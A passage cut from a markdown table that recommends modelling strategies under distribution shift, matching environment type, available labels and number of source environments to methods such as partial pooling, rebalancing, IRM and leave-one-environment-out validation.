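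| Known environment, relation unchanged | Few labelled examples | Several | Use partial pooling |
| Known sources, but the target's frequency may change in each | Labelled examples from training | Two or more | Rebalance source and target, then run a stress test |
| New environment | Many labelled examples | Any number | Train on the new data, and keep older models only if they improve its held-back error |
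| New environment | Few labelled examples | Two or more | Train several candidates on the old data, and use the new examples to choose or combine them |
| New environment | Inputs only | Two or more | Adapt only if subject knowledge shows which mechanism is stable; otherwise proceed as if there were no data |
| New environment | None | One | Use pooled training if only small changes are likely; otherwise choose inputs from subject knowledge |
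| New environment | None | Two | Compare relations between the two and test subsets of inputs; do not tune IRM by leaving one out |
| New environment | None | Three or more | Compare pooled, rebalanced and stable-input models with a penalty method, leaving out each environment in turn |
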